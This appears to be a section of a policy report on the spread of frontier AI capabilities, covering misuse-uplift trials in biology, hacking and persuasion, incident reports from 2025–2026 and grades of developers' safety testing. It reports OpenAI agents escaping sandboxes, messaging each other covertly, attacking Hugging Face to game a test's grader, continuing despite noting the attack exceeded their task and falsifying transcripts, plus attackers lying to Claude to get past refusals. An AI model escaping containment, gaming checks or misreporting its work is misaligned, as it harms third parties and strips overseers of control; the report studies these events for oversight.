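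The hardware is getting more concentrated at individual sites. The record for compute in one data centre has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled every year, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate, a data centre designed to match today's record that takes fourteen months to build will open with a quarter of the compute of the new record-holder. Only companies with tens of billions of dollars to spend, such as OpenAI with its roughly $50 billion for 2026, can keep pace for long. Chinese developers are also limited by chip supply. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake American models without foreign ones, and he supports export controls for that reason.

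Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, so these are an advocate's figures, and measuring "AI work" involves a good deal of judgement. If the figures are even roughly right, cheap models are spreading very widely while the money for the next generation of data centres still goes to closed developers. Krikorian also thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which controls what the model can remember and do. Customers may be unable to leave that software even if they can swap models freely.

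AI-assisted research could turn a steady lead into a growing one. In the model of falling costs, everyone's methods improve at the same rate, g. Suppose instead that the leader's own AI systems help it improve its methods 8-fold a year, while followers manage 6-fold. Each year, the leader then gains as much as if its budget had risen by a third relative to theirs. After five years, the total gain is the same as if its relative budget had more than quadrupled. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the company already ahead benefits most.

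Followers have AI assistants too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic its commercial success. An assistant half a year out of date is still good, and small laboratories are held back by a lack of compute to test their ideas. So far, the measured lags don't suggest that leaders are pulling further ahead. The ECI gap went from about 7 points to 8, and AISI's cyber lag shrank until mid-2026. But a growing lead would appear first in models that nobody outside the company can test. If the leader stopped selling its best models, followers would also lose access to answers they might use for distillation.

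It is well established that frontier capabilities are copied quickly, but not that reaching them first has stopped depending on budgets. If it had, a developer with little compute should sometimes reach a new capability first, and none of these measurements contains such a case. Moonshot's behaviour is also evidence against this. It had less money than its American rivals and good reason to look for a way around scale, yet it built the largest open model in the world. By its own account, its models had set the record for size among open models in nine of the previous twelve months.

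## Controlled experiments on how much AI helps attackers

If open-weight models match the frontier after about half a year, anyone who can rent a server will soon have dangerous abilities that only a few companies hold today. How much this adds to misuse risk depends on how much more harm people can do with a model than without one. In biology and persuasion, researchers have tested this by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. In hacking, much of the public evidence comes from letting a model attack a practice network by itself.

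### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds almost nothing, however alarming the text, because an attacker could have read the textbook. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

and marginal risk is the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

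Experiments usually measure only an attempt's chance of success. Researchers pay volunteers to try a task, so they don't learn whether a helpful model would lead more people to try. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, for an average of 0.1 successes a year. A model that raises the chance to 1.4% raises the average to 0.14. If ten more groups also try because the model makes the attack seem feasible, the average rises to 0.28. A trial can therefore show a modest effect when the increase in risk is much larger.

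"Existing tools" also change with every release. If each of ten successive open models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully claim that its own model adds little, but the ten together multiply the chance by 2.6. A developer deciding whether to release one more model can reasonably compare it with what people already have, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparation needs to consider the combined effect of the whole series.

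### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

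Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

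More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. Participants with models did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It meets the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but one such result among several tasks could be luck. Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the data to pool all the tasks, and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others.

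The trial makes it very unlikely that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, since more than nine in ten failed even in a fully equipped laboratory. It can't rule out that AI doubles a beginner's small chance of success, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, five people completed the core tasks using only ordinary web pages and videos, so part of the risk exists without AI.

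### Bad advice and unpractised hands

One explanation for why the models helped so little is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by examining the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so poor bench work seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a method and a combination of materials that could have worked, so the success rate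 at the bench was as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21%.

If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, the internet group did better only at the final step of this task.

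Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore out of date as an estimate of how much a current model can help a beginner, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Better advice would not remove the practical difficulty, since more than half of those who had the right materials and method still failed.

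The trial doesn't contradict the judgement some developers made in 2026 that their newer models could help well-resourced actors. A state weapons programme already has the laboratory, materials and practised staff that the volunteers lacked, so advice on design and troubleshooting could help it more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that even basic university training may increase the benefit, because trained people ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed the models' effect, but hardly any participants had such experience, so this is weak evidence that it makes no difference.

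### Biology on a screen

Models help far more when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of them.

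In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using only the internet. Odds ratios sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If 20% of people could write such a protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% could with a model. AISI had some model-written protocols tried out in a laboratory to check its scoring, but a test by a skilled person doesn't show whether the novice who wrote the protocol could carry it out.

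These results differ considerably from those of the early trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage, and a RAND exercise in which access to a model did not significantly change the viability of attack plans. The tasks differed, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it would now be hard to argue that models only repeat what a search engine can find.

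### A network without defenders

AISI tests models' hacking ability with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In April 2026, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

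With only ten attempts each, if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed a second network, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version had never completed it. So the improvement is probably real, and it came without the release of a new model.

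OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics use GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber tests to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the importance of Mythos. This may be fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but the similar scores are no reason to worry less about the spread of such abilities, since two companies reached this level at nearly the same time.

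The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one in several ways. The model starts inside it, so it doesn't have to break in. The network has no human defenders or active defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. If a real defender had a 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would get through 32 steps unnoticed only about 19% of the time. Failed attempts also have no consequences in the simulation. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, but in a real company the first failure might alert the staff and ruin the remaining attempts.

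AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests have no comparison group, so they don't directly measure marginal risk. A gang that already employs a human expert gains speed and scale from the model, while people who could never have hired one gain a new ability.

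A trial with people could separate these two effects. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that AISI commissioned, in which 157 participants of different skill levels worked on hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial ended in January 2026, about three months before Mythos Preview was announced, so it can't show how much a model of that ability would help attackers.

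Defenders can use the same abilities. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had frontier models search a test version of their own research platform for mistakes in its setup. The staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help defenders who have the time and staff to act on what the models find, but the exercise didn't measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

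### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people in Britain had text conversations with a model or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

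| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the control group (points) | Additional shift with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and had spent about eight paid hours on research. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence.

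The AI's advantage seems to come from writing a lot very quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Cheap models can also write quickly, so they may share much of this advantage, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only models they considered frontier systems.

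Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before a vote. The researchers also paid participants to sit through a conversation, which a campaign couldn't do for millions of people.

Cost matters even where AI is no better than a person. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A propagandist who could replace them with software might reach many more people for the same money, provided those people were willing to reply.

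Cheap AI persuasion could also either concentrate power or spread it out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model good enough to replace professional persuaders could favour whoever can afford to deploy it most widely. If everyone buys from the same few developers, those developers gain power too, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. An open-weight model would weaken that control and could help a small charity compete with a rich opponent. Participants heard from only one persuader in each conversation, so the results don't show what happens when both sides of an election have equally good AI. The two sides' effects might partly cancel out, leaving the advantage with the side that can reach more voters.

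### Safeguards on downloaded weights

AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't block them. A closed model's score with its safeguards on therefore understates what an attacker could do with an equally capable open model. Suppose a closed model could solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, but its safeguards block 90% of attempts. Testing it through the public service would give a score of 8%, but an attacker using an equally capable open model without working safeguards could solve 80%. Hong and colleagues' trial avoids this problem because its models ran without classifiers.

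Safeguards on closed models are often weak in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But some safeguards are improving quickly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the later model's safeguards for certain kinds of request. It has still found weaknesses in every system it tested. As safeguards on closed models improve, releasing an equally capable open model adds more risk.

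### What still limits an attacker

A serious attack requires several steps, so the benefit of help with one step is limited by the attacker's chance of completing the others. Suppose an attack needs a good plan, the right materials and skilled execution, and a novice has a 20% chance of managing each. The whole attack then succeeds 0.8% of the time. A model that raises the chance of a good plan to 90% raises the overall chance to 3.6%. For an expert who also starts with a 20% chance of a good plan but has a 90% chance of managing each of the other two steps, the same model raises the overall chance from 16% to 73%. Both attackers become 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but the novice gains less than 3 percentage points while the expert gains 57.

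The three fields differ in how much of the chain a cheap model can supply.

| Field | What a model can supply | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The whole text conversation | People willing to talk, and repeated contact |
| Hacking | Most or all steps inside a weakly defended network | A way in, a worthwhile target and a chance to escape notice |
| Biology | Planning, design and troubleshooting | Materials, a laboratory, practical skill and time |

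Cheap access to AI comes closer to being enough for persuasion than for other kinds of misuse, because almost anyone with a computer could produce arguments of the quality that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The main obstacle is getting an audience, which politicians, media companies and the owners of large platforms already have. Cheap models therefore let many more people persuade on a small scale, but those with large audiences keep their advantage.

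Hackers have many potential targets and can reach them from anywhere through software. An attacker who runs a cheap model against a thousand small firms doesn't need it to work on most of them. The damage depends on how many of the firms have left known flaws unrepaired, so ordinary security updates can lower the risk whatever happens to the models.

Biology has the most obstacles left and the greatest potential damage. A free model helps most people very little, because they have no laboratory and don't know how to work in one. It may greatly help the comparatively few people who have a laboratory and the skills to use it, and lack only the right plan. Counting the people who can download a model therefore overstates the number of new biological attackers, while a trial on beginners may miss the group that matters most.

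These obstacles may not last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents outperformed the median expert at automating laboratory work and at evading the screening of DNA orders. These results come from test problems, but they concern two of the barriers that remain even when attackers can easily get good advice. If laboratory machines take over the manual work, the need for practical skill, which most of Hong and colleagues' volunteers lacked, would protect society less. Society would then depend more on controls on materials and equipment, and screening companies would need to test their systems against current models.

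## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

Unlike trials, which test what people could do with AI, incident reports record what people and their AI systems have already done. The best-documented cases so far mostly involve state-linked groups and the leading AI companies themselves, rather than the lone attackers and careless newcomers who should appear in these reports if they are the main danger.

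Some of the reports describe deliberate misuse, and others describe unauthorised actions, in which a system goes beyond what its operator allowed, even if nobody meant any harm.

### Deliberate misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into a handful of the targets. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the operators got around this by lying about who they were and why they were asking. Anthropic's monitoring eventually picked up the sustained activity,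 and the company spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts.

GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can get, so Anthropic expects less experienced groups to be able to mount similar attacks. But this group had money and professional organisation. It also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. Checking would have been harder for a group without experts. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's account, which names no victims.

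Anthropic's next major disclosure, in September 2026, covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It included five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one, someone asked for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic's safety classifier blocked the request in May, about four months before the disclosure. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers blocked this person's access to Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimates that the weaker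 ones helped only a little.

Neither case shows that anyone meant to build a weapon, since the same research can help scientists develop vaccines or recognise dangerous natural strains. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Google described a cruder attempt that week, in which someone asked its Gemini model for complete instructions for making biological weapons.

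Unlike the novices in the laboratory trials, the people in Anthropic's biology cases included professional researchers, some apparently with state backing and access to laboratories. This fits the earlier finding that good advice should most help attackers who already have the equipment and skills. It may also reflect which cases Anthropic chose to publish. The company told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, that these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also said that lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

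Capital FM notes that the only misuse case in the report involving Anthropic's best models, Fable and the Mythos class, was distillation. The other cases involved the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They included surveillance built to identify dissidents, so cheap models can help concentrate power as well as help criminals.

Much less has been published about criminals using open-weight models, because the developers of those models can't monitor their users. The chikungunya case shows how misuse can move out of sight. According to Business Standard, the applicant reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically rerouted refused requests to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. As closed models get better at refusing, recorded misuse could therefore fall while actual misuse stays the same.

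### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented unauthorised action began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models ran as agents inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

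OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

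No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the software flaws they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. They therefore looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on because they expected a second check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

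Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. Like the coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, they pursued something other than what their developers wanted. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat again.

The sandboxes failed first, but OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents. Its OpenAI technical report gives the dates:

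| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
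| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July, one day after it made the connection but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reach the internet.

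Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI instead attributes the discovery to its own alert on 19 July about activity inside its network. The two companies then found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

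METR's investigation was unusually thorough, but it did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's handling of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The investigators had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They also say they considered, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The message count comes from a direct record, so it is more certain than METR's conclusions about why the agents acted as they did.

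### Other companies, other tests

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that they arose from misconfigured tests dating back to April, so disclosure may have taken nearly four months. A fourth case followed in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). In August, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) reported unauthorised actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, again during security tests.

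The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face led other companies to look harder for events that had already happened, or to disclose them sooner. The accidents may also share a cause, such as a mistaken belief about how secure sandboxes are.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's Attorney General alleges a pattern of accidents, including OpenAI's agents gaining unauthorised access to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists Australian government websites among the alleged targets. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

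A later incident suggests that detecting problems faster isn't enough if people are slow to respond. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

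### Why large companies dominate the record

The companies responsible for these accidents are among the richest AI developers, and they employ safety researchers and security staff. This fits the assumption in *Racing to Ruin*, that the most advanced developer creates the danger, better than it fits the view that risk rises mainly because careless newcomers enter the field.

There are good reasons to think the pattern is partly real. Large developers had the most capable agents and deliberately ran them without the usual safeguards. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, while a small firm that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions does nothing comparable. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products, which were switched off for the test, would have identified the attack as unsafe.

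But large companies also have the best chance of discovering their accidents. OpenAI had monitoring tools, complete records of many agents' reasoning and outside experts to help interpret them. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to study roughly one week of events. Even then, the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A student who leaves an agent running overnight on a rented server may keep no records and never learn that the agent broke into somebody's computer.

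Companies don't always disclose the incidents they discover, either. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public when the state sued. IBTimes UK points out that the larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI published only about a third of the cases it knew about, even though it was under intense scrutiny.

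Differences in how often incidents are discovered and published could greatly distort the public record. Suppose, hypothetically, that large developers have 100 incidents a year, discover 80% of them and publish a third of those, so the public hears of about 27. Suppose also that small developers and private users have 1,000 incidents, discover 5% of them and publish 5% of those, so the public hears of two or three. Large developers would then account for more than 90% of published incidents, although small developers and private users had ten times as many incidents.

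Only so much harm can stay hidden in this way, because victims can notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, even if the agent's operator doesn't. If agents run by small operators were regularly wrecking companies' systems, some of those companies would probably have reported it by now. Minor break-ins and failed attempts are much easier to miss. A victim may also mistake the agent for a human hacker, or have no way to trace it to its owner. Unlike Hugging Face, most victims won't have a capable security team or an intruder whose owner comes forward.

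Few small operators had the means to cause such an accident when these reports appeared. The model mainly responsible for the attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and open-weight models were still roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, though OpenAI expects them to reach comparable abilities soon. Small operators will also have far fewer agents. A private user who can afford to run ten agents can't recreate a group of 1,200, but could still do serious damage with a stolen password.

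The record therefore shows that money and safety staff don't prevent accidents, but it can't show that small developers are safer.

### What better reporting would measure

Published incident totals vary enormously with what people count, so more press releases from large companies won't settle who causes most of the harm. OpenAI's totals are 27 and more than 80, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A useful register would need one definition that separated attempts from successful break-ins, and break-ins from actual damage. For each event, it would record the model, who ran it, whether its weights were public, and when the event began, was noticed, ended and became public.

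It would also need to record how much each kind of developer uses agents. If a large developer ran its agents for a thousand times as many hours as a small one and had ten times as many incidents, the small one would have a hundred times as many incidents per hour. An inspector with time to visit only one of them should still visit the large one, but a hundred such small developers would together have ten times as many incidents as the large one. Readers can't tell these situations apart from published incident counts, because companies don't normally publish how long their agents run.

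To account for incidents that operators never notice, investigators could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals, which compares two independently compiled lists. Suppose victims report 40 break-ins by agents running on open-weight models, and the companies that rent out chips find 30, six of which the victims also reported. The victims then reported 20% of the break-ins that the rental companies found. If they reported the same share of all such break-ins, the total is about 200. The true number would be higher if conspicuous incidents were likely to appear on both lists, or if many people ran their agents on their own hardware, which rental companies can't monitor.

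Finally, someone has to establish what caused each incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. OpenAI could grant most of this access because it owned the models and had kept the records. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, but the transcripts exist only if the user saved them, and the training data stay with a developer who may have had no part in the incident. Investigators would have to start from the victim's records and might not be able to identify the user.

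## Assessments of developers' safety testing

Incident reports can't establish whether small developers are careless, but the tests that developers say they ran before releasing a model are easier to compare. These comparisons partly support the claim that newer, lower-cost developers do less safety work, since several leading open-weight developers publish no tests for dangerous abilities. But some very rich companies also do badly, and the companies with the best records have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

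### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

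| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Published tests of its flagship model for biological and hacking risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes (Muse Spark) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No details (GLM-5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
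| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Yes, but few (Grok 4.1) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No (V4) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No (Mistral Large 3) |

All four companies without such tests are known for open-weight models. Three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. Budgets don't explain the ranking well, because xAI scored below Z.ai even though xAI may have used more compute to train Grok 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-5. Age doesn't explain it either, since Z.ai was founded in 2019 and Anthropic in 2021. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of money, country and openness.

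The scores also measure how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey have the five highest scores, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, has little to do with testing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just publishes little about it. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

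Good documents don't guarantee good practice either. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company tests for a broad range of dangers. In July, the month the index came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. According to the index, outside testers also finished examining OpenAI's model only after the company's own staff had used it widely for some time.

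### Safety documents for open-weight models

Nobody seems to have counted how many open-weight releases came with dangerous-capability tests. The nearest substitute is Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). They searched the model cards (descriptions written for a model's users) of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% of the models had cards with safety-related terms, and about half had cards with terms for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

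A keyword match doesn't show that anyone ran a test. Many model cards contain only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no detail on how often or under what conditions. The share with real tests is therefore probably well below 75%, although some developers may publish their tests elsewhere. Many popular models are also so small that testing them for help with biological weapons would be wasted effort.

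The number of safety terms depended mainly on who made the model. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, used few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so developers that document risks poorly don't seem to lose users. If the same is true of testing, developers have little commercial reason to pay for it.

A small developer can still test thoroughly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the checks on an open Swiss model before its release. Its developers tested it in five languages, including Serbian, in case its safeguards worked less well in a language with less training data. They also tested "abliterated" copies, which they had modified to stop refusing requests. A security firm examined its hacking ability, and two Swiss government bodies examined its overall risk and its knowledge of weapons. The safety lead then advised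 on whether to release it.

### Tests by public institutes

Governments can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, because they can download it. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has done this with several Chinese models. In 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models and reported security shortcomings. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking later that year. The Commerce Department has an interest in American companies' success, so it is useful that other institutes sometimes run the same tests.

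According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published no results for the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an agent. CAISI found a mixed picture:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack.
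- It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.
- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also held out longer against new attacks than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

The absence of the documents was therefore a poor indicator of how the model behaved. CAISI did not remove the model's refusal training, so these results show only what a user could get by asking. CAISI published only capability results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that evaluation gives no information about safeguards.

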